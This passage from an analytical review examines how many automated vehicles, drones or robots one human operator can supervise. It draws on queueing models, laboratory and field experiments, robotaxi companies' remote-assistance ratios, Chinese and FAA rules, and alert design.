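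None of the formulas includes fatigue. Cummings and Mitchell's sessions lasted 30 minutes and Olsen and Wood's participants worked for no more than two hours, so the averages come from fairly fresh operators. If operators notice or understand things more slowly later in a shift, a number of units they can handle in the first hour may be too many in the sixth. The same number could also be too few during a quiet night, when operators have so little to do that their attention lapses.

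### What simulation adds

A discrete-event simulation can relax most of these assumptions. The program keeps a list of future events, such as "vehicle 3 stops at 10:04:10" and "the operator finishes with vehicle 4 at 10:04:25". It jumps from one event to the next, updating the queue and scheduling any new events that result. After thousands of simulated hours, it can calculate the longest waits as well as the average. Designers can make failures come in clusters, give some vehicles priority, mix drones with ground vehicles, or add a noticing delay, all without needing an equation for the result.

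The longest waits may matter more than the average. If units wait in the queue for an average of 39 seconds, many will not wait at all and a few will wait several minutes. Fan-out would be the same if every unit waited 39 seconds, but a wait of several minutes could let a drone run out of fuel or leave a stopped vehicle blocking an ambulance.

Donmez and colleagues measured how waits caused by inefficient attention rose with utilization, then added that relationship to a simulation so that simulated operators responded more slowly when they were busier. The simulation then reproduced the experimental results more accurately and made better predictions for teams with a different mix of vehicles. Predicting results for new teams is the harder test, because a model with enough adjustable parts can often reproduce the data used to build it.

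Designers need such predictions before they build a fleet. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, argue that a useful model has to show how changes to the team or the system's design will affect performance. Fan-out can do this only by assuming that neglect and interaction times stay the same after the change. A simulation can let these times change, but someone has to specify how. If no one has measured how recovery time grows with the number of units, for example, a simulation of 30 units has to rely on a guess, and running it thousands of times will not make the guess more accurate.

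## What experiments found when they varied the number of units

Queueing models can predict how long stopped vehicles wait, but not how well a person keeps track of a larger fleet. Researchers have tested this by giving people different numbers of units to supervise, and their results disagree widely. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (Bogg and Birrell, 2025) reports earlier estimates of two to twelve units per person. Other studies have used more units, including sixteen missiles and a hundred robots.

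Bogg and Birrell attribute much of the disagreement to experiments that combine monitoring with intervening. Someone who solves each problem in ten seconds can supervise many more units than someone who needs two minutes, even if both monitor equally well.

### Watching vehicles without helping them

In their own experiment, Bogg and Birrell asked 24 people to monitor simulated automated vehicles and find any that had become stuck or stopped driving themselves. Participants assigned each vehicle they found to an imaginary remote operator and did nothing further with it. Everyone monitored three, five, seven and nine vehicles, for 15 minutes at each number.

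The control room in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) showed each vehicle as a video of a drive around Coventry, with all the videos on one 50-inch screen. A timer showed how long a vehicle had been stopped, and a short message gave the reason, such as congestion. The video's border normally turned amber once the vehicle had been still for ten seconds.

Vehicles stopped often, for about 20 seconds on average. About once every ten minutes, each one also made a longer stop that the researchers designed to tempt participants to intervene. For example, it might remain stopped after a traffic light turned green. A 15-minute trial therefore included four or five longer stops with three vehicles, and 13 or 14 with nine.

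Participants had the best situation awareness with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. The researchers concluded that people could temporarily monitor nine without a significant loss of performance. Coventry University's press release about the experiment, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), instead describes a considerable drop in performance with nine and gives five as the number one person can monitor safely.

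Both descriptions could be true if average performance fell but the fall was not statistically significant. The researchers chose 24 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of f = 0.25, which they call small to medium. An effect of that size means that the average scores for the four fleet sizes vary about a quarter as much as scores within each fleet size. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect, so it is weak evidence that nine vehicles are as manageable as seven.

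Participants took an average of 13 seconds to respond. Some of this delay may have been deliberate, because they knew that most stops were short and that the border would turn amber after ten seconds. They were experienced drivers but had little experience of monitoring, so trained operators might manage more vehicles. Each trial lasted only 15 minutes, and operators might manage fewer vehicles as they tire over a full shift.

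### Why three vehicles can be too few

With three vehicles, participants tended to micromanage. They often misjudged which situations needed a person and handed over vehicles that would have continued by themselves.

Across all fleet sizes, over half of the unnecessary interventions occurred while passengers were getting in or out. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and participants could not see whether the passengers were making progress. Another 22 percent occurred at traffic lights. In general, the longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (r = 0.83).

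This suggests why a small fleet might encourage micromanagement. An operator with three vehicles can watch one stand still for 45 seconds and grow increasingly doubtful, while an operator with nine is more likely to be looking at another vehicle when the passengers finish boarding. But Bogg and Birrell's figures for the causes of interventions combine all four fleet sizes, so they do not test this explanation directly.

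In each trial, the researchers also left out the amber border during one long stop. Without it, participants intervened more often, both when a vehicle might need help and when it clearly did not. In signal detection terms, they had lowered their response criterion. The researchers had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help. They think the border had reassured people by showing that the vehicle had registered its own stop. But the stop without a border always came at the end of a vehicle's video, so its timing may also have affected the result.

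Bored operators in the four-hour simulation by Cummings and colleagues also did more than the task required. An unnecessary handover may do little harm if a remote operator is free, but it takes that person away from any vehicle that needs help. Three vehicles may be enough to occupy someone who also has to solve the problems, because that work would fill some of the idle time.

### From one vehicle to two, and from four aircraft to ten

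Shoffner and Feng (2024), in *Simultaneous Remote Monitoring of Multiple Automated Vehicles*, compared monitoring one simulated vehicle with monitoring two. People detected failures about as accurately with two vehicles as with one, but their workload was higher. This suggests that they maintained their accuracy by using spare capacity, which they might need for a third vehicle or an emergency.

Twenty years earlier, Scholtz (2004) had also judged, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, that one operator could feasibly control two units. Scholtz analysed data on robots that drove partly by themselves across desert and woodland. An operator could also combine one robot with a different task, but would then have trouble staying aware of the robot's situation.

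According to the magazine Aerospace America, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology flew five real drones at the same time, but each supervisor monitored only one. They then ran simulations in which one person monitored several aircraft, and asked operators for comments on the displays.

Operators also saw static mockups of a display for ten aircraft and said that monitoring that many would greatly reduce their attention to the rest of the control station. The researchers concluded that increasing from four aircraft to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new interface. A consultant who heard their presentation took it to mean that more than four aircraft would be problematic.

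The evidence does not support a limit of four. Nobody measured how well people supervised ten aircraft, and a still picture doesn't show how often aircraft need attention or how much the software handles alone. Operators can recognise a crowded display from a mockup, so their comments are a good reason to redesign it. Michael Politowicz, one of the NASA researchers, told the magazine that the number depends on what operators have to do, and that results for one kind of aircraft may not apply to another.

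### When the operator also has to act

Ruff and colleagues varied the number of drones and the amount of automation in a 2002 simulation, which Chen and colleagues summarise. Participants supervised one, two or four drones that attacked targets, either manually or with an automated aid under management by consent or by exception.

Participants' situation awareness fell with every method as the number of drones rose, and it fell most when they worked manually. They had the best awareness and destroyed the most targets per missile with the aid that asked for their consent. That aid involved them in each decision but didn't leave them to do all the work.

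The benefit depended on how reliable the aid was. When it was always right, people who gave consent trusted it more as the number of drones increased. When it was right 95 percent of the time, they trusted it less with more drones and worked harder because they double-checked its advice. An occasional error can therefore do more harm in a larger fleet, where the operator has more recommendations to check. A 2004 experiment by the same group, with two or four drones, did not find significantly better performance with consent, and its participants rarely used the automation.

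Cummings and Guerlain reported a much higher limit in 2007. Their participants supervised missiles in flight, sometimes choosing one to redirect to a new target, while also answering messages. They could control up to sixteen missiles before their performance got worse. Chen and colleagues note that this is close to the limit of seventeen aircraft found in studies of air traffic control.

A missile in flight needs much less attention than a search drone because it steers itself, and the operator mainly decides which missile to send where. Under time pressure, participants also settled for a missile that was good enough when a better one was available. A limit of sixteen therefore allows for some poor choices, which might be unacceptable in another job. By contrast, four drones were enough to cause long waits in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, where the average intervention took more than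 a minute.

Wang, Lewis and colleagues showed in 2009 that the limit can vary even with the same robots. In a simulated search for disaster victims, people supervised four, eight or twelve robots. Those who both chose the robots' routes and used the cameras to look for victims performed better with eight robots than with four or twelve. Others only directed the exploration, or only operated the cameras while the robots followed set routes. Workload was much lower for those who only operated the cameras, which suggests that route planning was a large part of the burden.

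### Five, ten and fifteen inspection drones

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured awareness, workload and output in the same experiment. Six drone pilots, five of them licensed, supervised simulated drones that inspected five buildings. The pilots wore headsets that showed the site as a miniature three-dimensional model. The drones flew themselves, but pilots could reroute them or fly one by hand, for example when it lost its satellite position.

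Each pilot completed three seven-minute sessions, one each with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked the pilot about the drones and the progress of the inspection.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
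| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Waypoints inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Waypoints inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Xu and colleagues found that pilots' awareness of drone status fell by about a quarter when the number of drones rose from five to ten, and hardly any further at fifteen. They nevertheless conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones while maintaining situation awareness. That seems optimistic for ten drones, although averages from only six pilots are imprecise.

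The average for mission progress combines two opposite trends. Pilots' scores for naming the buildings where drones were working rose from 0.65 to 0.80, but this question probably became easier, because with fifteen drones and only five buildings, "all of them" is a good guess. Their scores for saying how many buildings had a finished side fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Changing the number of units can thus change how hard an awareness test is without changing what the operator knows.

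Output per drone is also hard to interpret because the site had only 532 waypoints. If each counts only once, fifteen drones could have inspected at most 35.5 each on average, even with a perfect supervisor, so part of the drop from 38.2 to 32.1 reflects a shortage of waypoints.

Pilots also supervised larger fleets differently. With five drones, they intervened manually more, and one described rerouting drones to finish the smaller buildings first. With fifteen, they relied more on the automation, and the same pilot prioritized keeping the drones safe over improving the plan. Another pilot repeatedly went through a mental checklist of spacing, progress, alarms and batteries. The experiment therefore compares supervision styles as well as fleet sizes.

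Most of the professional pilots considered five drones realistic for actual flights. One called ten "pushing it" and would fly fifteen only in a simulator. Two suggested grouping drones by building so they could monitor and command each group as a whole.

### When the fleet changes size

A fleet may grow or shrink during a shift as drones fail, recharge or move to other jobs. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the size of the last swarm affects how people cope with the next one. Thirty-four people recruited online watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

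Sixteen participants saw clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number of drones changed by no more than two between clips. Compared with when swarm size had not changed, they tended to report the same or lower workload after a small increase, and the same or higher workload after a small decrease. The changes had little effect on accuracy.

The other 18 participants saw swarms of 8 to 24 drones, whose size changed by up to 16. When the change was at least eight drones, the differences in workload began to disappear. But participants became less accurate when the swarm grew by eight drones and more accurate when it shrank by eight.

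Hunt and colleagues suggest that small increases in the number of units let people adjust gradually, while small decreases leave them with some of their earlier workload. They think a large change is abrupt enough to remove both effects. The results for small changes could also occur if people adjust their ratings too little from one clip to the next. The researchers compared averages and did not report significance tests.

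The loss of accuracy matters more for a control room than the ratings do. If it also occurs in longer tasks, an operator who suddenly receives eight more units may monitor the whole fleet less well for a while. A seven-second clip is too short to show how long that would last. The researchers also did not intend the vanishing drone to represent a real failure.

How much an operator has to keep track of can depend on what the drones' video shows as well as on the number of drones. In *Understanding Situation Awareness in Multi-UAV Supervision*, Jia, Shridhar Alva and colleagues had people monitor a simulated wildfire through video from several drones. Participants answered questions less accurately when the video showed more targets or when events came in clusters. They also did worse on questions about the whole scene than on questions about particular objects.

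### One commander and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, conclude that one person can. They studied two swarm commanders during a field exercise that the US defence research agency DARPA ran at Fort Campbell, an army base, in November 2021. The swarm's small drones and ground robots searched a mock town for printed tags representing things such as explosives, hostile fighters and intelligence.

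On 16 November, the team put 91 real vehicles in the launch area. The commander, wearing a virtual reality headset, started a prepared plan of eight tactics, each for several vehicles. During the first 35 minutes, 74 of the real vehicles set off, many of them more than once. The team later added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles in all, though not necessarily at the same time.

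A commander could order surveillance of a building without choosing any vehicles. Software then selected nearby ones with suitable cameras, and each vehicle planned its own route. Vehicles that blocked one another first tried to resolve the conflict themselves. If they failed, the commander could tell them to move a short distance and plan again. Drones with low batteries flew home on their own.

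The swarm contains about a hundred machines, but the commander deals with groups for routine work, so the group becomes the unit for calculating workload. A group that carries out one tactic has its own neglect time and interaction time, much as a single vehicle does in the fan-out formula.

Suppose a commander has eight groups and each needs 15 seconds of attention every five minutes. The groups take up 40 percent of the commander's time, whether they contain five vehicles each or fifty. Suppose also that each of 100 vehicles has one problem an hour that takes a person 60 seconds to solve. Solving them all would take 100 minutes of work an hour, which one person can't do. If software solves nine out of ten, the rest take ten minutes an hour, and the groups and problems together keep the commander busy 57 percent of the time.

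Group command therefore keeps routine work from growing with the number of vehicles, but problems with individual vehicles still add work. A swarm of a hundred is manageable only if the vehicles solve most of their own problems or the mission can continue without the ones that fail. The mission in the exercise continued after hostile tags disabled many vehicles soon after launch, but a taxi company could not ignore a hundred stranded taxis.

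### How often the commanders were overloaded

The researchers estimated each commander's workload every five seconds, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. They counted 60 or more on a scale of 0 to 100 as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 percent) reached that level. During the busy first 35 minutes on 16 November, the share was 16.2 percent.

Overload did not rise steadily with the number of vehicles.

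| Shift (November 2021) | Vehicles listed before the shift | Estimates in the overload range |
|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 72 of 761 (9.5%) |
| 11th, 16:30 | 26 simulated | 0 of 401 |
| 13th, 14:30 | 74 real, 20 simulated | 25 of 1,123 (2.2%) |
| 16th, 10:00 | 91 real, 30 simulated | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) |
| 18th, 13:30 | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0 of 1,046 |

The highest share came from a shift with only 26 vehicles, all of them simulated. Another shift that afternoon, with the same number of vehicles but a different commander, had no overload. Two commanders shared the largest swarm, on the 18th, but the researchers have workload estimates for only one of them.

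The commander's activity seems to have mattered more than the size of the swarm. The highest estimate, 70, came while the commander on the 16th was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked and whether returning vehicles had finished their tasks or been disabled. Later in the shift, the same commander was overloaded for more than three and a half minutes while working out how many vehicles were still active and which drones needed new batteries. Both times, the commander was recovering awareness of individual vehicles, which commanding them in groups had otherwise made less necessary.

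The longest overload of the exercise, on the 17th, lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. It came during repeated communication failures, after the team had restarted the system with just 30 simulated vehicles. Both commanders said that choosing particular vehicles for a tactic increased their workload. One commander felt "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose the vehicles, because a mistake might have launched a real drone near the safety crew.

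The overload figures are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using a model of a different task, supervising one simulated aircraft. The noise meter failed in every shift, and stress seems to have raised the estimates of physical workload. The commanders rated their own overall workload at 33 out of 100 on average, while the estimates averaged 47.

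Both commanders had helped develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week, so their results may not apply to newly trained operators. Other people changed batteries, watched for accidents and revived disabled drones. The researchers did not test what the commanders knew about individual vehicles. The exercise is good evidence that an expert with a support crew can direct a large swarm, but it does not contradict experiments in which people keep track of ten drones less well than five.

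### Why the limits differ

The table compares the tasks. A dash means no figure for participants.

| Study | What operators did | Units | Participants | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoffner and Feng | Detected failures | 1 or 2 vehicles | – | Accuracy, workload | Similar accuracy, higher workload with 2 |
| Ruff and colleagues, 2002 | Attacked targets with drones | 1, 2 or 4 drones | – | Awareness | Fell as drones increased |
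| Bogg and Birrell | Spotted stuck vehicles and handed them over | 3, 5, 7 or 9 vehicles | 24 | Awareness, monitoring | Awareness best with 5, monitoring with 5–7 |
| Aerospace America on NASA Langley | Commented on static mockups | 10 aircraft | – | Opinions | Concern about divided attention |
| Wang, Lewis and colleagues, 2009 | Planned routes and searched for victims | 4, 8 or 12 robots | – | Search performance | Best with 8 |
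| Xu and colleagues | Supervised, rerouted and sometimes flew drones | 5, 10 or 15 drones | 6 | Awareness, output | Less awareness, more total output |
| Cummings and Guerlain, 2007 | Redirected missiles and answered messages | Up to 16 missiles | – | Task performance | Limit of 16 |
| Hunt and colleagues | Spotted a vanished drone | 4 to 24 drones | 34 | Accuracy, workload | Depended partly on the previous swarm |
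| Adams and colleagues | Gave tasks to groups | 17 to 190 vehicles | 2 | Estimated workload | Overload in 3.1% of estimates |

The time that operators spend on each unit explains much of the spread. Suppose the Coventry participants had needed to solve the problems themselves. If each vehicle ran for ten minutes on average before it needed 60 seconds of help, the queueing model from the previous section would give these results:

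| Vehicles | Time spent solving problems | Average wait in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 12 s |
| 5 | 44% | 28 s |
| 7 | 59% | 51 s |
| 9 | 73% | 83 s |

With nine vehicles, nobody would be watching the fleet almost three quarters of the time. A person who can comfortably monitor seven vehicles may therefore manage only four or five if the job also includes helping them. But if each vehicle needed help only once an hour, helping nine would take up about 15 percent of the operator's time.

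Taking full control of a vehicle is even more demanding. Colley and colleagues quote Hashimoto and colleagues, who asked how many more operators a fleet of N vehicles needs while its usual operator is driving one of them. The answer could be as high as N − 1, if each of the other vehicles also needs a person. The number of vehicles that need help at once can therefore matter more than the size of the fleet. In their roadworks experiment, Colley and colleagues gave 23 people up to four simultaneous requests.

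Group command and reliable automation raise the limit because they reduce the number of things the operator must attend to separately. This is why the missiles and the DARPA swarm are at the top of the range, while drones that people guide more closely are near the bottom. Differences in practice probably contribute too, since the swarm commanders had years of experience with their system, whereas most of the Coventry participants' experience was in driving.

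Researchers also define "too many" differently. In the building inspection, ten drones covered nearly twice as many waypoints as five, and fifteen covered even more. Results from the same six pilots in the same sessions favor fifteen drones if only output matters, but five if the pilot needs to know which drones are in trouble.

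## How many units per operator are used in practice

Robotaxi companies report far more vehicles per person than most laboratory participants could supervise. In early 2026, the US company Waymo had about 43 vehicles for every remote assistant on duty, and the Chinese company WeRide reported 40. Chinese government guidelines allow only three vehicles per remote safety officer. Much of the difference arises because the figures cover different people, vehicles and kinds of work.

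### Seventy agents for three thousand vehicles

In *Advice, Not Control* (2026), Waymo states that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026, when its fleet had 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent on duty, an estimate from two round numbers. Waymo keeps its official ratio confidential and declined to give it in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026).

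The 70 agents are those on duty at any one time, not everyone Waymo employs or contracts for the job. Keeping 70 people at work around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, or about 294 people working 40 hours each. Counting all 294, there are about ten vehicles per agent. The 70 also include a specialist team that deals with collisions, the police and towing, so fewer than 70 are available for ordinary requests.

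The fleet of 3,000 vehicles includes any that are charging or parked. Waymo's vehicles drove about four million miles a week, or 23,800 miles in an average hour. About 1,190 were driving at any one time if they averaged 20 miles an hour, or about 1,590 if they averaged 15. That makes 17 to 23 moving vehicles per agent, roughly half the ratio for the whole fleet.

The fleet has grown since. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put it at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. Waymo doesn't publish exact fleet sizes (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026). Dividing the October estimate by February's 70 agents gives about 60 vehicles per agent, but the number of agents may have changed too.

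Waymo's agents answer requests from vehicles instead of watching them. According to the company's letter, a vehicle sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and software passes it to a free agent certified for that type of question. The agent might check whether a passenger has left the car or suggest a path around an obstacle. Most exchanges last seconds, and the agent then returns to a shared pool to wait for a request from any vehicle. While waiting for an answer, the vehicle keeps making its own driving decisions, and it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

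### What other American companies disclose

Tesla's operators also work from a queue of requests and connect to a vehicle only when software assigns it to them. Unlike Waymo's agents, they can drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. An operator who is driving one car can't answer requests from others, so even rare remote driving could take up a substantial share of the working day. Tesla's letter doesn't give a ratio of vehicles to operators.

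Zoox, another robotaxi company, adjusts its ratio during the day. It tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. A limit on how busy each person may be would be more useful to Zoox than a fixed ratio, because the same number of vehicles can produce much more work on some days than on others.

In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. The office also found no federal standards for remote assistance, and therefore no federal limit on how many vehicles one person may assist.

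Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by March 2026. The company attributes the drop to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. The percentages don't show whether total work fell, since other kinds of request could have become more common.

### Forty vehicles or three

WeRide (2026) announced in its annual results that its remote assistance ratio in China had gone from one person per 10 vehicles in 2024 to one per 40. It credited an upgraded assistance system and software that resolved rare situations better. At that ratio, about 20 people could cover its fleet of more than 800 robotaxis in China, which includes test vehicles. However, the company doesn't specify whether the ratio covers all employed assistants or only those on duty, or whether it includes vehicles that are out of service.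 WeRide presented the change to investors as a saving in labour costs.

In Pony.ai's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), chief technology officer Tiancheng Lou said that three people per 100 robotaxis were enough to keep daily operations running. Lou was explaining how the cars park and charge themselves at depots, and compared this with taxi drivers who clean, charge and maintain their own cars. The figure could easily be mistaken for the remote assistance ratio, about which Lou said only that it had improved significantly.

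The limit of three comes from the Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Fully autonomous taxis may use remote safety officers in designated areas if safety is assured and the city government approves. The ratio of officers to vehicles must be "no less than 1:3", so each officer can supervise at most three vehicles. Taxis with less advanced automation need a safety officer on board. The ministry gave no reason for choosing three.

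These officers have a much more demanding job than Waymo's agents. The guidelines require them to be able to take control of a vehicle in an emergency. According to the China Academy of Transportation Sciences' drafting notes for an industry standard (2025), they watch the vehicles and their surroundings during normal operation. When something goes wrong, they report it and, depending on how serious it is, drive the vehicle themselves, have it pull over or work with staff on the street.

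A limit of three vehicles seems cautious for monitoring, since the participants in Coventry monitored five to seven well. It seems less cautious when an officer has to take over driving one, because the other two are then unwatched.

WeRide's ratio doesn't necessarily break this limit. Its remote assistants may be different people from its remote safety officers, or its vehicles may operate under local pilot schemes with their own rules. WeRide doesn't explain in its announcement how the two figures relate.

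From 1 July 2027, China will also require manufacturers to ensure that automated systems, including robotaxis, are as safe as human drivers, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Vehicles that meet this standard might need less supervision, which would weaken the case for a limit as low as three per operator.

| Source | Vehicles per person | People counted | Vehicles counted | Work |
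|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 | On duty | Whole fleet | Answering requests |
| Waymo, same data | 17 to 23 | On duty | Moving, on average | Answering requests |
| WeRide, March 2026 | 40 | Not specified | Not specified | Remote assistance |
| Pony.ai, second quarter of 2026 | 33 | Daily operations staff | Robotaxis | Charging, parking and similar jobs |
| Chinese Ministry of Transport, 2023 | At most 3 | Remote safety officers | Fully autonomous taxis | Monitoring and taking control |

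### From a fleet ratio to a workload

A ratio shows how busy people are only when combined with how often vehicles need help and how long each job takes:

share of time busy = V × r × h / 3,600

V is the number of vehicles in service per agent on duty, r is the number of requests per vehicle per hour, and h is the average handling time in seconds. Suppose each agent has 20 vehicles in service, each vehicle sends two requests an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. The agent then has 20 × 2 × 30 = 1,200 seconds of work an hour and is busy a third of the time.

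The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions, still with 20 vehicles per person.

| Requests per vehicle per hour | 15 s each | 30 s each | 60 s each | 120 s each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 17% | 33% | 67% | 133% |
| 4 | 33% | 67% | 133% | 267% |

Above 100 percent, requests arrive faster than people can answer them. The same ratio of 20 to 1 can therefore leave an agent almost idle or with more work than they can do.

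Counting parked vehicles can also inflate the estimate of an agent's workload. If each vehicle sends two requests an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, using 43 vehicles per agent instead of 20 raises the estimated share of time spent on requests from 33 to 72 percent. The higher figure would be misleading because parked vehicles are unlikely to send as many requests as moving ones.

Waymo says its vehicles resolve most requests themselves, but that isn't enough to work out how much work is left for agents. A vehicle may resolve a request before any agent opens it, or after an agent has already spent time studying the scene.

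The formula also helps to interpret WeRide's change from 10 vehicles per person to 40. If people are as busy as before, each vehicle must need only a quarter as much of their time, because it needs help less often, its problems are quicker to solve, or both. Alternatively, people may have been idle for much of 2024 and be busier now. The ratio alone can't show which explanation is right.

If each vehicle makes one request an hour and each request takes a minute, the 70 percent rule would allow 42 vehicles per person. That is close to the ratios for Waymo and WeRide, so their figures are plausible without assuming unusual human ability. The calculation doesn't show that either company's operators have that workload.

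### Why a request service can exceed laboratory limits

The operator of the six delivery vehicles had to notice that vehicle 4 had stopped, and had to catch up on the other five afterwards. Waymo's agents do neither, because each vehicle detects its own trouble and nobody keeps track of the whole fleet the way the building inspection pilots had to.

A Waymo agent deals with one vehicle during a request and none between requests. The figure of 43 is a staffing ratio, like the number of customers per employee at a call centre, so comparing it with the nine vehicles in the Coventry experiment is misleading.

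The vehicles must also be able to wait safely. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe even if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Aurora's letter describes remote staff as advisers who cannot drive the truck. A waiting vehicle can still cause harm if it blocks the road.

Sharing requests among a pool of agents also shortens waits. Suppose agents are busy 70 percent of the time and requests take 30 seconds on average to handle. In the simplest queueing model, a request to a single agent with a fixed group of vehicles waits 70 seconds on average. If ten agents share the requests from all ten groups, each agent does the same amount of work, but the average wait falls to about two seconds because a request waits only when all ten are busy.

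Waymo can't get the full benefit of a pool of 70 because agents take only the types of request they are certified for. If only three people on duty can handle a rare type, all requests of that type must go to those three.

### What the service leaves unsolved

An agent starts every request without knowing the street, the vehicle's route or what happened a minute earlier. In Mutzenich's experiment, people needed about five seconds just to choose a direction from a video of an obstacle. Waymo reduces the problem by having the vehicle send a specific question, which an agent can answer quickly without understanding the whole scene, though that answer can be wrong.

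Markey's office cites a case the NTSB investigated, in which a Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The office suggests that a slow connection or unfamiliarity with US road rules might have contributed, but presents no evidence for either. The agent may instead have misread the scene, having only just seen it. Whatever the cause, the case weakens the companies' assurance that their vehicles reject unsafe advice, because a vehicle that asks about something it can't interpret may have no good way to check the answer.

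Remote operators who only answer requests can also miss problems that the vehicle doesn't detect, so someone else has to report them. Tesla's passengers can ask for help, but an empty car or a delivery vehicle has no passenger to do so. China's remote safety officers could notice such problems because they watch the vehicles continuously, which is the main argument for paying for one officer per three vehicles.

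Even when the average workload is only 30 percent, delays can occur if many vehicles need help at once. If 300 vehicles each sent a 30-second request at the same moment and all 70 agents were free and qualified, the last vehicles would get their answers after two and a half minutes. Waymo had a backlog like this in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights. Many of its vehicles asked for confirmation at dark junctions, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

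Ratios also leave out shift length and breaks, so staff at two companies with the same ratio could end the day with very different levels of fatigue. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

### Aircraft

Air traffic controllers do maintain awareness of everything they are responsible for, and they handle fewer units at once. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets an alert level for each sector, a block of airspace under one controller or a small team. The standard baseline is 5 aircraft at once if they take 3 minutes to cross the sector, 10 if they take 6 minutes, and no more than 18 however long they take. Below the maximum, this works out to one new aircraft every 36 seconds, so the baseline limits the rate at which work arrives as well as the number of aircraft. Exceeding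 it prompts a review of the traffic, and managers can adjust it for a particular sector.

Remote towers, where controllers watch an airport through cameras, raise the same counting problem as robotaxis, because one centre may serve many airports while each controller handles only one at a time. European guidance uses the term "multiple mode" only when one controller serves two or more airports simultaneously, which is the only arrangement that increases the number of airports per controller.

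The FAA's standard rules for small drones, known as Part 107, forbid a person to act as remote pilot for more than one drone at a time. An operator can get a waiver by showing that the flights would be safe, as companies that stage drone light shows do. The European Union's standard scenarios, which let operators make certain riskier flights without individual approval, also limit a remote pilot to one drone at a time. A company that wants one person to supervise several delivery drones therefore needs permission based on its own equipment and procedures, so the ratio approved for one company is weak evidence of what another could do safely.

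The Predator drone normally needed one pilot and one sensor operator. The US Air Force tried "multi-aircraft control", which its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047* described as letting one pilot fly up to four Predators. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator, so four aircraft needed five people instead of eight. With four aircraft per pilot, the number of aircraft per crew member rose only from 0.5 to 0.8.

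Having one pilot control four aircraft works best when no more than one of them needs the pilot at a time. A Predator crossing empty airspace needs little piloting, while one following a car may need frequent changes of course. If each aircraft independently needs the pilot's full attention 10 percent of the time, two or more will need it at once about 5 percent of the time. If each needs it 20 percent of the time, that overlap rises to 18 percent. A second pilot could take over one of the aircraft at those moments, but would have to be on standby and would start without knowing the situation.

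## Designs that shorten the recovery

When vehicle 4 stopped, the operator lost time at five points, from noticing the amber marker to catching up on the other vehicles. Designers have built aids for each of these delays, but some that save time at one point add delay at another.

### Alerts that encourage waiting

An alert should help operators notice problems sooner. In Bogg and Birrell's control room, however, people intervened more often when the amber border was missing, so the border seemed to discourage intervention.

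Each of the 24 participants saw four stops without the border. Two were meant to tempt them to act, and two were stops they should have ignored. There were only 48 stops of each kind, but participants intervened significantly more often in both than when the border was shown. Bogg and Birrell suggest that people find it hard to leave something unfinished and tend to prefer acting to waiting. On this view, the reassuring border made it easier to wait.

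This helps when passengers are loading luggage, but not when the vehicle is stuck. The border's colour depended only on time, so it could not distinguish the two cases, and it changed in about two thirds of all stops. The short text messages beside each video were a better guide. Participants intervened 92 percent of the time when a message contained a request for help, and left the vehicle alone 94 percent of the time when it didn't.

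A message that gives the reason for a stop, such as the rule about vehicle 4's solid line, should also shorten reorientation. Some participants in Coventry asked for a camera inside the vehicle or updates on boarding.

Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle confirm when a stop is going as expected and send nothing when its confidence is low, so that the missing message prompts the operator to step in. This could work for an operator who watches every vehicle continuously, but it seems risky for one who is busy with another vehicle, because a missing message is easy to overlook. A vehicle that has misread the street may also have high confidence and send a confirmation by mistake.

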